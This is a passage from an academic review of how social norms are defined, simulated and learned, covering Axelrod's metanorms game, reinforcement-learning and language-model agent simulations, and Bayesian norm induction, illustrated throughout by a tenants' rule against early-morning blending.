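Dietrich and Spiekermann think that attitudes and conforming behaviour are typical effects of norms, and that a norm exists because of a "social norming process". Their baseline condition is that enough members have communicated to enough members that they want the conduct to be obligatory. To communicate this, someone must express the wish and someone else must perceive it. In one example, a neighbour announces at a meeting that people here now keep the noise down after 10pm, and everyone nods and sees the others nodding. The process can also happen without words, as when London commuters tut at someone standing on the left of an escalator.

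Dietrich and Spiekermann's main argument compares norms with promises, which bind because someone made them, whatever the parties feel later. They also imagine a group whose members each dream, independently, that the others expect some behaviour. When they wake, they all believe the others have these expectations, come to share them and act accordingly. Dietrich and Spiekermann hold that this group has only the illusion of a norm, because nobody has communicated anything. The example is a weaker objection to the account by Brennan and his co-authors than to some others, because their account requires members to know about each other's attitudes, and a belief from a dream that happens to be true is not knowledge. The example also matters little for predicting behaviour, since Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that apparent norms can have the same consequences as real ones.

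The comparison with promises is imperfect too, because norms fade unless people keep renewing them. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that new members may never receive the original communication, and that long silence can signal that people no longer care. But they also allow silence to express support, so under the blender rule, silence at 5am could mean either support or indifference. A modeller would need other evidence, such as messages between tenants, to tell whether the norm still exists.

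Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest that such a norm might give people a reason to comply if the group set it autonomously, justified it with publicly acceptable reasons, or consented to it unanimously.

### An objection borrowed from the philosophy of law

Hart developed his view partly by criticising the command theory of law, on which laws are the general commands of a sovereign whom people habitually obey. Lawless argues that Bicchieri's account of norms has the same faults. In her later work, a person's preferences depend on the conduct and opinions of a set of people she calls their "reference network". In Lawless's comparison, this network corresponds to the sovereign, and the preference for deferring to it corresponds to the habit of obedience.

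Hart's first objection was that a parliament can issue commands only because earlier laws define who belongs to it and how it legislates. Lawless applies this to Bicchieri's example of mothers in Sierra Leone who may avoid giving newborns colostrum, the first breast milk, because their mothers-in-law disapprove. Norms about family roles presumably give mothers-in-law their authority. If those norms depend on the opinions of village elders, something must give the elders their authority, and the regress continues.

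The best reply is that Bicchieri's definition requires people to care about certain opinions but doesn't require those who hold them to have authority. Ana may care what Ben thinks simply because he lives on the other side of the wall. Lawless answers that background norms typically determine whose opinions matter. That is probably true, but it concerns how people come to care, and "typically" is too weak to generate an infinite regress. The reply saves the definition but doesn't explain, for example, why the tenants listen to Ben's complaints and ignore his lodger's. Lawless notes that Hart's own account of social rules may be open to the same argument.

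Hart's second objection was that some laws give people powers, such as the power to make a contract. Norms do too. Where custom allows it, one person can save another's place in a queue, and Ben can perhaps make it acceptable for Ana to blend early by telling her he doesn't mind. A defender of Bicchieri could translate this power into a requirement that nobody complain if Ben gives permission. Lawless objects to such translations partly because nobody could list every word or gesture that would count. This is a serious problem for a programmer, but a less serious one for Bicchieri, whose tenants can use their judgement.

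His argument is more convincing about norms that leave someone without a power. In a sexist workplace, employees may treat a female manager's orders as requests. They need not disapprove of her giving orders, because they don't recognise that she has given any. This is hard to describe with a definition based on conformity to rules.

Lawless instead locates norms in public practices of representing conduct as right or wrong, provided that people generally cooperate with those representations. Suppose Ben knocks on the wall to complain about Ana's noise. If she apologises, she accepts that the noise was wrong and that he may complain. If she explains that her child is sick, she accepts only that he may complain. If she ignores him, she accepts neither, and much depends on whether the other tenants side with her or with Ben. A model that recorded these responses, rather than only counting knocks,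 could distinguish a claimed exception from defiance.

### Acting by completing patterns

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that people act much as a language model writes, by predicting what comes next. The central question is "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Their formal setting resembles a Markov game in which observations and actions are pieces of text, each actor sees only part of the state, and nobody receives a reward. For Ana, one step might go as follows:

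1. She receives an observation *o*ₜ: it is 5am, and she is in her kitchen with a blender and some frozen fruit.
2. The observation enters her workspace *z*ₜ, a temporary sequence of texts that holds whatever bears on the decision.
3. A search of her memory *M*ₜ finds the stored text most similar to a query, perhaps that Ben knocked on the wall last time. This joins the workspace.
4. A pattern-completion network *p*, which works like a pre-trained language model, adds answers to questions such as what kind of situation this is and what kind of person Ana is.
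5. Her policy turns the workspace into a final prompt, φ(*z*ₜ), and draws an action from the network's predictions: *a*ₜ ~ *p*(· | φ(*z*ₜ)). If the completion is "Ana waits until seven", she waits.
6. A record *m* of the whole episode goes into memory, so that *M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {*m*}.

If the observation also mentioned a sick child who needs blended food, the network might well predict that Ana runs the blender. Nobody would have to write this exception in advance, but the network's prediction could still be wrong.

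The theory defines conventions by how changes to memory affect behaviour. If Ana is sensitive to convention, she becomes more likely to blend as a larger fraction *f* of her memories of neighbours keeping quiet is replaced with memories of neighbours blending. This resembles Bicchieri's question about whether a truthful person would stay truthful among liars.

Leibo and colleagues formally define a sanction as information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more probable. This seems too broad. If Ben mentions that the power is off until six, someone who was about to use the blender probably won't, but Ben hasn't disapproved of anything. The useful idea is that sanctions teach bystanders. When Ana complains to a friend about a noisy neighbour, the neighbour loses nothing, but the friend learns what people consider rude. Subtracting a penalty from one agent's reward doesn't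 teach other agents in this way.

Behaviour is then normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The convention must also be "generic", meaning that it holds in a large group of people who are mostly strangers. A rule about keeping quiet that was known only to four friends would therefore not count as a norm, however strictly they enforced it.

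Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit norms, which they follow without being able to state them precisely. A new tenant who reads a notice about quiet hours stores an explicit norm in memory, and it affects her only when she recalls it. With repetition, the norm can become part of the network itself, just as fine-tuning changes a language model's parameters, and she then keeps quiet without thinking about the notice. Most people never learn the norm for conversational distance as a rule. The distinction helps explain why people behave appropriately even when distracted. Following an implicit norm takes only a short completion, while applying an explicit one may take a longer chain of reasoning that a distraction can interrupt.

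### Is one mechanism simpler than a utility function?

Leibo and colleagues argue that rational-choice theories need a built-in drive to maximise utility and a utility function that the modeller supplies for each context, while their own theory needs only pattern completion. They treat weighing consequences as a practice that people learn and others enforce, as when a journal rejects an economist's paper for violating the axioms of expected utility. They conclude that Occam's razor favours their theory because pattern completion can reproduce whatever rational choice explains.

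This argument is based on the number of mechanisms and ignores what the network contains. Bicchieri's formula represents Ana with a few payoffs and one number for her sensitivity to the norm. A large language model has billions of parameters, fitted to text by people who already have norms and often write about noisy neighbours. In Leibo and colleagues' example, the actor needs no memory that plates are inedible because the network has already learned this. If such an actor keeps quiet at 5am, it may just be reproducing the norm that the theory was meant to explain.

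Leibo and colleagues have a partial answer. The same network can be used in every situation, whereas a rational-choice modeller chooses new payoffs for each one, and small changes in those payoffs can reverse the result. This is an advantage, but a modeller using their approach also has choices to make, including which questions the actor asks and which memories it starts with.

Leibo and colleagues' claim that pattern completion can reproduce everything rational choice explains is also a weakness. Bicchieri's formula gives an exact threshold for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, which an experiment could refute. Pattern completion gives no threshold until someone runs a particular network, and another network might give a different one. Leibo and colleagues rely on illustrations and earlier studies, and do not test their theory directly against a rational-choice model. They conjecture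 that populations tend to keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them.

So they haven't shown that their theory is simpler, but they have a better case that it covers more. It allows preferences to change with experience, and it can handle norms with no material effects, such as the one against bright hats at funerals. Bicchieri's formula gives such norms no weight. They also cite research on expert Hadza bow makers, who didn't understand some of the trade-offs in their designs and mostly justified their choices by tradition. This fits pattern completion well, but copying successful elders could also be a sensible way to maximise results when experiments take a lot of resources.

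Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains less about how culture originated. It starts with adults who already know how to behave, so it can describe how a newcomer learns the blender rule more easily than how a group with no norms would develop one.

### A norm that everyone follows and privately rejects

Suppose all the tenants in one building keep quiet until 7am and complain about anyone who doesn't. Each privately thinks the rule is pointless but believes the others support it. In a second building, everyone approves of keeping quiet until 7am and knows the others do too, but they all run their blenders at 5am and nobody comments. The accounts disagree about which building has a norm of keeping quiet.

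| Account | Quiet building, private rejection | Noisy building, private approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | yes, if complaining and complying amount to acceptance | no |
| Brennan and co-authors | no | yes |
| Bicchieri | yes, if enough prefer quiet on condition that others expect it | yes, on the same condition, though nobody follows it |
| Dietrich and Spiekermann | yes, on the baseline condition | no |
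| Leibo and colleagues | yes, if the complaints follow a wider convention | no |

Brennan and his co-authors think the quiet tenants wrongly believe that they have a norm. Bicchieri thinks they do have one, and Lawless sees this as a strength of her account because it explains why changing people's private opinions may not change what they do. Dietrich and Spiekermann allow support to be pretended, because a legislator's vote counts even if she secretly disagrees. They also consider stricter versions of their condition. The quiet building has no norm if support must be sincere, but it has one if people need only believe that the support exists.

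This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "norm", since everyone could agree on the facts about both buildings. But the choice of definition affects what data a researcher should collect. An attitude theorist needs an anonymous survey of what tenants think, and Bicchieri needs to know what tenants believe about each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann would want to know what the tenants have communicated, while Leibo and colleagues would look for patterns of praise and complaint.

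### The five questions applied to the blender rule

The philosophical accounts of norms as attitudes or practices mainly state when a norm exists. They give no procedure for applying it, so a programmer would have to combine them with another formalism. The table therefore shows how the group itself would settle exceptions under these accounts.

| Question | Labelled sentences | Logical rules | Mutual expectations | Attitudes and practices | Learned patterns |
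|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What conduct, and when? | running a blender at 5am, as worded | whatever meets the written conditions | blending in the situations the modeller includes | the kind of noise that tenants criticise | acts that the network treats as similar in context |
| Whom does it bind? | the person a worker selects | anyone the conditions cover | tenants in the chosen population | those whom the group holds to the standard | people in roles that the network associates with quiet |
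| What makes it in force? | the data record only a guess at agreement | a designer includes the rule | enough tenants have the right expectations and conditional preferences | acceptance, known attitudes or communicated support, depending on the account | a widespread convention of sanctioning |
| How does the sick child count? | a worker writes another sentence | a higher-priority rule defeats the first | the modeller changes the situation or the payoffs | tenants accept the parent's excuse | the child's need enters the context and may change the prediction |
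| How can one learn it? | ask people to write and label rules | have experts or language models write formulas | measure what tenants expect of each other | survey attitudes and observe criticism | train on text and store memories of sanctions |

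## Simulating how norms arise and persist

Bicchieri's formula allows one building to be silent at 5am and a similar one to be noisy, but it doesn't explain how either gets that way. Researchers study this by simulating norm emergence, in which a shared norm arises from interactions among agents without anyone imposing it. They specify how the agents act and what makes them change, run the program many times, and record whether a norm appears and how long it lasts.

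### Axelrod's norms game

The best-known early simulation is Robert Axelrod's from 1986. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rewrote the program from his description and ran it far longer than 1986 computers allowed.

The game has 20 agents, each with two traits. Boldness is an agent's willingness to defect, and vengefulness is its willingness to punish defectors. Each trait has one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, which the program sets at random at the start. A generation then runs as follows:

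1. An agent gets a chance to defect. The program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any particular other agent would see the defection.
2. If the agent's boldness is higher than *S*, it defects. It gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
3. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Punishing costs the punisher 2 points and the defector 9.
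4. Once every agent has had four chances to defect, the program compares total scores. Agents at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Random additions or removals bring the total back to 20.
5. Copying is imperfect. Three binary digits encode each trait, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping.

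The copying need not represent birth and death. It can also stand for people imitating whoever seems to be doing well.

In a block of flats, defecting could be running a blender at 5am, *S* could be how well the noise carries that morning, and the punishment could be a knock on the wall. If all 20 tenants run blenders, each scores 3 − 19 = −16 per round before punishments, compared with 0 if nobody does.

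Punishment can strongly deter defection, but punishers lose points while every agent benefits from the deterrence. When *S* and everyone's vengefulness are both 0.5, a defector gains 3 points but can expect 19 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 punishments, which take away about 43. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher, so the punisher pulls ahead of the defector but falls behind any agent that did nothing. While defections are common, vengeful agents lose these points repeatedly and leave fewer copies. Vengefulness declines until boldness is safe, and the norm collapses.

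Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each and got three different outcomes. He still concluded, correctly, that boldness would be high and vengefulness low most of the time. In 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm almost always collapsed.

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. If an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the 18 remaining agents may notice, again with probability *S*. An agent that notices can give up 2 points to make the non-punisher lose 9. The same vengefulness trait governs both kinds of punishment. The norm against defecting became established in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

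### After the first hundred generations

Galan and Izquierdo got the same result at 100 generations, when the norm had become established in almost all of their 1,000 runs. When the runs continued towards a million generations, the norm usually collapsed.

The reason lies in how much a player gains from boldness when everyone is fully vengeful. Selection depends on relative scores. A defector gains 3 points and each rival loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. But the defector can expect 19*S* punishments, which take away 171*S* points, while each rival expects to lose only 2*S* points by punishing it. Defecting therefore improves the defector's relative position only if 169*S* is less than 4, so *S* must be below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

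Under an established norm, agents defect only when others are very unlikely to see them. An agent that sees a defection can safely ignore it, because the others are just as unlikely to notice that it did nothing. Agents that don't punish therefore score slightly higher than those that do. In many generations there are no defections, so vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score and can drift downwards by chance. If vengefulness is low when a bold agent next appears, boldness spreads.

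Initial conditions matter only for a while. Copying errors can turn any combination of traits into any other, so the share of time the model spends in each state in the long run is the same wherever it starts. *Axelrod's metanorms models* notes that without copying errors, the model could get stuck in any state where all the agents were alike. That would be a different game, in which Axelrod's condition about favourable starts would be right.

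Galan and Izquierdo also changed the metanorms game in several ways, one at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Copying errors fall from 1% to 0.1% per digit | the norm collapses much sooner, and the collapse is more lasting |
| Cost and penalty of punishing non-punishers fall to a tenth | the norm collapses quickly and stays collapsed |
| Gain from defecting rises from 3 to 10 | the norm holds in almost all runs |
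| The better scorer of two randomly chosen agents leaves a copy, 20 times over | the norm collapses quickly, and in the long run almost always |

In the third result, surprisingly, a greater temptation to break the norm makes it more secure. With a gain of 10, defecting is worthwhile when *S* is below 11/169, or about 6.5%. Defections are then visible often enough that agents who ignore them get caught, which keeps vengefulness high. Galan and Izquierdo point out that this works only because one trait controls both kinds of punishment. If the two were separate, agents could keep the norm themselves and leave others to enforce it.

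A million generations may seem irrelevant to any human group, though Galan and Izquierdo fairly reply that the model doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. Run length is not the main problem for Axelrod's conclusion, because weaker penalties for non-punishers and a different copying rule both make the norm collapse early. Axelrod's original penalties were also extreme. In a single round, an agent could gain 3 points by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish.

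Lower penalties seem more realistic too. Tenants who may complain about a neighbour's blender seldom criticise other neighbours for staying silent. People have informal rules about enforcement that vary substantially across societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. But that study uses "metanorm" for any such rule, so its evidence doesn't show that people commonly punish those who fail to punish others.

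### Learning how to punish

Axelrod's agents inherit their vengefulness and can punish in a single step. Agents in newer reinforcement learning simulations learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, and they must also learn how to punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to study silly rules, which are enforced norms whose content does not directly affect anyone's welfare.

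The simulated population has 12 agents, 8 of which play in each episode. The agents see only the coloured pixels around them, and they can move, turn and fire a "punishing beam". Eating a berry earns 4 points, and there are enough berries for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one, each further berry earns it only 1 point. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it has trouble learning which one caused the loss.

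People face similar problems. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, mentions Latin American groups who add ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most can give no reason except tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease.

The 2022 experiment compared three conditions:

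- **No rules.** Firing the beam at another agent costs the shooter 20 points and the target 35.
- **Important rule.** An agent that eats a pink berry changes colour, though only the others can see this. Anyone who hits it with the beam gains 15 points instead of losing 20.
- **Silly rule.** The important rule applies, and eating berries of one harmless colour has the same consequences.

Agents did better overall with the important rule than with no rules, and better still when the silly rule was added. This happened even though the group loses a net 20 points each time an agent punishes an offender (15 gained minus 35 lost).

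Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to a difference between enforcing a taboo and complying with it. To punish an offender, an agent has to notice the change of colour, get close and aim. These skills are the same whichever berry the offender ate, but agents must learn to avoid each berry separately. A second taboo gives them more offenders to practise on, and once a group punishes reliably, its members find it easier to learn to avoid the poisonous berry. Practice matters because an agent gains 15 for hitting an offender but loses 20 for hitting anyone else, so firing increases its reward on average only if it is right more than four times in seven.

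Any second rule that agents often broke would presumably give them the same practice, so the experiment doesn't show that pointless rules are special. The benefit may also be temporary. The 2020 version reported better outcomes in the middle stages of learning, and once agents enforce rules well, a ban on harmless berries can only lower their scores.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) gives a different argument for silly rules, based on information. A tenant who sees her neighbours complain about shoes left in the hallway learns that they probably still enforce the building's more important rules. In the paper's simulations, a shock made members underestimate how many others would punish violations. Groups with many silly rules then kept more of their members and were less likely to collapse, provided the rules were easy enough to follow and enforce.

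Both arguments concern groups that already have norms. In the berry experiment, the researchers decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. Punishers earned 15 points, whereas in Axelrod's model they lost 2, which was his main difficulty. Köster and colleagues say that the 15 points can represent any reward that people get from punishing, including an internal one. This assumption is reasonable for studying how a group learns to enforce a taboo, but it leaves out how the taboo and the willingness to enforce it arose.

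### Norms that nobody prefers

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lets the agents determine the content of the norm. Every agent receives a public record of sanctioning opportunities, which shows who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it punished. Choosing not to punish counts as approval. One intended application is traffic, where competing companies may refuse to reveal what their cars are trying to maximise and human drivers can't report their rewards, but anyone can signal disapproval by honking.

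Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour the agent sees. If the predicted probability of disapproval is 50% or more, the agent earns a bonus for punishing. If it is lower, the agent loses points for punishing, normally twice as many as the bonus. Each agent's classifier is private, so agents can disagree about what the group disapproves of.

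Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In the first, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so everyone benefits if they all plant the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time away from eating, which tempts agents to leave it to others. In the second game, apples grow only if agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other, and agents can again leave the work to others. Agents change colour according to the work they last did, which makes it easier to spot those doing none.

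Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups of ordinary learners, both in 20 runs of the berry game and in 10 runs of the cleaning game. On average, the most common berry came to occupy more than half of the field. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from a change in how agents used them. Agents can also zap each other just to get at food, but with the classifier they punished departures from the group's established colour more heavily. This fits Axelrod's definition of a norm as regular behaviour backed by punishment.

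Some groups settled on blue berries, although no agent preferred blue and either of the other colours would have suited half of them better. If agents happened to plant blue early and zapped those who didn't, their classifiers learned to approve of blue, and the resulting punishments kept the norm in place. This supports the view that a norm can persist without serving the group. It also shows how much can depend on a few early accidents, since groups with the same rules and preferences ended up with different colours.

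Vinitsky and colleagues built into their agents a motive to punish as the group does. They assume that people have this motive, citing experiments and anthropological work on human punishment. Their simulation explains which norm a group of such agents will adopt, while Axelrod tried to explain why anyone would be willing to enforce a norm in the first place.

To help the agents keep their norms, the researchers also stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. Without this, the group's earnings rose quickly at first and then fell. The researchers couldn't establish why, but perhaps when punishment suppresses a behaviour, the classifier no longer receives examples of it and stops identifying it as disapproved of. The metanorms game has a similar weakness, because when everyone follows a norm, agents have no occasion to enforce it. A stronger temptation helped in that game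 by producing more violations, and a silly rule did the same for Köster's agents. In these three quite different models, enforcement seems to last only if agents regularly have violations to punish.

Agents that learned only from sanctions they witnessed themselves still earned more than ordinary learners, but less than agents with the full public record. Tenants are probably in between, because they overhear some complaints themselves and learn of others through gossip.

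### Conventions among language models

Agents built from language models start with far more knowledge than any of these learners. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), used a naming game to test whether groups of these agents could agree on a convention without a leader. In each round, two agents each pick a name from a list, such as single letters. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own last few encounters and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

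Groups of 24 to 200 agents came to share a single name. Some names won more often than chance would predict, even when agents with empty memories showed no preference between them. In those cases, the bias must come from how agents react to later successes and failures. Testing a single agent would miss this bias, which is a good reason to test groups as well as individual models.

The researchers then added agents that always used the same alternative name. Enough of these agents could make the whole group switch. The share needed ranged from a few per cent of the group to about two-thirds, depending on the language model and on which name the group already favoured.

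Centola, Becker and colleagues studied the same question with people in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, who earned money by agreeing on a name for a face. Once a group had settled on a name, paid confederates pushed for another. They succeeded when they made up about 25% or more of the group and failed when they were fewer. This agreed with the threshold that the researchers' theoretical model had predicted.

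The threshold is not always 25%. In the theoretical model, it depends on how much past experience people take into account, and the wide range among language models suggests that it also depends on how attractive the existing convention is. Both experiments also concern conventions, where nobody gains by deviating alone. A committed minority might move the start of blending from seven o'clock to half past six, but quietening a noisy building is harder because each tenant has to give something up.

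In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues studied how agents share a renewable resource. In one scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, the stock recovers to 50, and the agents can't take 15 tonnes each the next month. The agents can discuss the problem between catches.

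Most of the 15 language models tested let the stock collapse, and even the best one sustained its resources in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and also when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models. The effect of discussion is more informative because it suggests that agents used discussion to agree on how much to take.

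A language model that proposes equal quotas may be repeating what it has read, since its training text includes many accounts of overfishing and of how real communities solved it. This makes successes hard to interpret as norm emergence. Failures are more informative, because the models failed despite having read about the problem. The naming game is less open to this objection because no human norm favours one letter over another, but the models have still read about coordination, and possibly about the naming game itself.

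The pattern-completion theory of Leibo and colleagues has the same limitation. One way to reduce the problem is to use norms that can't be in a model's training data. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 50 silly rules, but its simulated communities follow a fixed rule from the start, so it tests whether a newcomer can learn a norm, not whether a group can create one.

### What a simulation can show

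If a simulation produces a norm, its mechanism is sufficient to produce it under the conditions the designers chose, but those conditions include much of what one might want to explain.

| Simulation | What the designers supplied | What the agents arrived at |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's metanorms game | the payoffs, and a single trait for both kinds of punishment | how bold and how vengeful to be |
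| Köster and colleagues | the taboos and a reward for enforcing them | skill at punishing offenders and avoiding taboo berries |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | a public record and a motive to punish as the group does | which berry to plant or which pollution to clean |
| Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli | trained language models, a list of names and points for matching | which name to use |

These simulations don't show that human norms arose in the same way. A building might be quiet because of metanorms, because residents imitated a few early risers, or because of a lease that everyone has since forgotten. Punishment isn't necessary for a norm to form, since simulated agents that infer rules from each other's behaviour can converge on one without sanctions.

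Comparing a simulation with human data is useful, but a match is weaker evidence for the simulation's explanation than it may seem. *Punish and Voice* reports a laboratory game in which people could contribute to a common fund. Its simulation gives agents a tendency to follow norms that grows or shrinks with the behaviour they observe, then checks whether they act like the human participants. The study claims only that the match supports its explanation as plausible, which is appropriate because a model with a different psychology might have produced the same contributions.

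Better evidence would come from predictions on which rival explanations disagree. For example, if metanorms keep a building quiet, tenants who ignore noise should get some of the blame that the noisy tenant gets, whereas if habit keeps it quiet, nobody should care who complains. Centola and his colleagues came closer to this standard than most, because they compared a predicted threshold with the behaviour of real groups.

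Such tests are more important because the results are sensitive to the model's parameters. Nobody knows how a tenant's pleasure in a smoothie compares with her embarrassment at a knock on the wall, let alone how large the penalty for failing to knock should be. Axelrod had to choose these numbers, and Galan and Izquierdo reversed his conclusion by changing them. They also found his written description ambiguous. It doesn't specify how the program keeps the population at 20, and they had to decide what happens when all the agents have equal scores, a choice that can significantly affect the long-run results.

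A model that is sensitive to an assumption can still be useful if the assumption corresponds to something real. The metanorms game suggests that it matters a great deal whether people who enforce a norm also criticise those who don't enforce it, and researchers could measure that in actual communities. The effect of the copying rule is harder to use, because no obvious fact about tenants would determine whether a random tournament or Axelrod's method describes them better.

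## Learning a community's norms from behaviour and sanctions

A tenant who moves into a quiet building needs to work out the rule about noise, ideally before breaking it, but she doesn't need to know how the quiet began. Her evidence is mostly what her neighbours do and how they react to each other. Silence alone is weak evidence of a rule. A neighbour's decision to wait until seven to use the blender he had ready at 5am is much stronger evidence, because he is giving up something he wants.

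*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that assumes the agents around it share a set of norms while pursuing their own interests. An apparent sacrifice of self-interest therefore counts as evidence of a norm.

### Norms inside a Markov game

Their setting is a norm-augmented Markov game. It adds two things to an ordinary Markov game: each agent has beliefs about which norms the group follows, and each agent pays a cost for breaking a norm that it believes in. A norm is a function ν (the Greek letter nu) that takes the history of an agent's states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation. The agent's reward becomes

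*R*′ = *R* − Σ *P*(ν) × *C*(ν) × ν(*h*)

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *h* is the agent's history, *P*(ν) is its belief that the norm is in force, *C*(ν) is the cost of breaking it, and the sum covers every candidate norm. Ana gains 1 more from a smoothie at 5am than from a later one. If *C*(ν) is 4 for the quiet rule, she should blend at 5am if her belief in the rule is below 0.25 and wait if it is above. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used simpler procedures in their experiments. Some agents ignored a norm until their belief in it reached 0.95. Others sampled a set of norms according to their beliefs, followed it for a few steps and then sampled again.

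The candidate norms are rules in a first-order language, so they can refer to any object with a given property without listing the objects. A prohibition pairs a type of action with a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a cell that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, when the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean it within 20 steps. The rule against running the blender before seven would be a prohibition, and the duty to apologise would be an obligation triggered by waking a neighbour.

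Obligations in this format have no priorities, so an agent deals with them in the order they arose. An apology that Ana has owed since the morning would come before a later promise to collect a child from school at noon.

### From a quiet morning to a belief

When the learner sees another agent take an action *a* in state *s*, it updates its belief in each rule by Bayes' theorem:

*P*ₜ₊₁(ν) ∝ π(*a* | *h*, *s*, ν) × *P*ₜ(ν)

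To update its belief that a norm is in force, the learner multiplies its old belief by the probability of the observed action if the norm were in force. It does the same for the possibility that there is no such norm, then scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

The probability of the action comes from a Boltzmann distribution:

π(*a* | *h*, *s*, ν) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*; ν))

*Q* is the total reward the other agent can expect from taking the action and planning well afterwards, given the norm. The formula makes better actions more probable but still assigns some probability to mistakes and violations.

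Suppose Ben has fruit ready at 5am. As before, a smoothie is worth 2 to him now and 1 later, and a violation lowers his payoff by 1, the figure Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used for prohibitions.

| | Value of blending now | Value of waiting | Chance that he waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Quiet norm | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Waiting is 1.86 times as likely under the norm. For easier arithmetic, call it twice. The learner starts with a belief of 0.05, which is odds of 1 to 19, and each morning that Ben waits doubles the odds. After five mornings they are 32 to 19, a belief of 0.63. After eight they are 256 to 19, or 0.93, and after nine they are 512 to 19, or 0.96, which passes the threshold of 0.95. (With the exact ratio, it takes ten.)

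If Ben blends one morning, the odds fall by about a third, so a single violation weakens the learner's belief in the norm but doesn't eliminate it. A morning when he has no fruit doesn't change the belief, because he would be quiet with or without the norm. Since the learner assumes that everyone shares the norms, three neighbours who each wait on three mornings provide as much evidence as Ben waiting on nine.

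This inference depends on knowing what Ben wants. The learner has a fairly accurate model of the other agents, including what earns them reward. If it wrongly assumed that Ben loved smoothies, it would mistake his indifference for restraint and infer a norm that doesn't exist.

Real groups have many norms at once, which makes exact inference impractical. The 68 candidate rules in the experiments can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore use a mean-field approximation, which updates the probability of each rule separately, as if it were the only norm that might be in force.

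### Three hundred steps in an orchard

The agents live in a simulated orchard and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Agents have territories, and their appearance marks them as cleaners, farmers or "egalitarians".

In the first experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents who followed five of the 68 rules. The table gives the learner's average results over 13 runs of 300 steps. Recall is the share of the group's norms that the learner accepted, with a belief of at least 0.95. Precision is the share of the accepted rules that were the group's norms.

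| Steps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had found about four of the five norms, but two-thirds of the rules it accepted were not norms of the group. This share grew with longer observation. Dividing the averages gives roughly 13 accepted rules, nine of them false. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision (the share of accepted rules that were real norms) was only 0.06, but the same calculation still gives about nine false rules. The number of false rules seems to depend mainly on the environment and the list of candidates, and much less on how many norms the group has.

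The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay its cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay it, and often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence that there was no duty, so its belief in the duty averaged only 0.4 at the end. A person would probably have noticed from the chasing that the farmer was trying to pay.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their learner's 300 steps with the millions that earlier reinforcement learners needed to acquire norms. Their method is fast, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Their learner started with a model of how the world works, knowledge of what the other agents wanted, and a list of possible norms that included every correct one. The earlier agents had to learn much of this from experience.

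Groups that followed all five norms earned more than groups with none, and far fewer of their apple fields dried up. The duties to clean the river contributed most.

### Why the learner accepts too many rules

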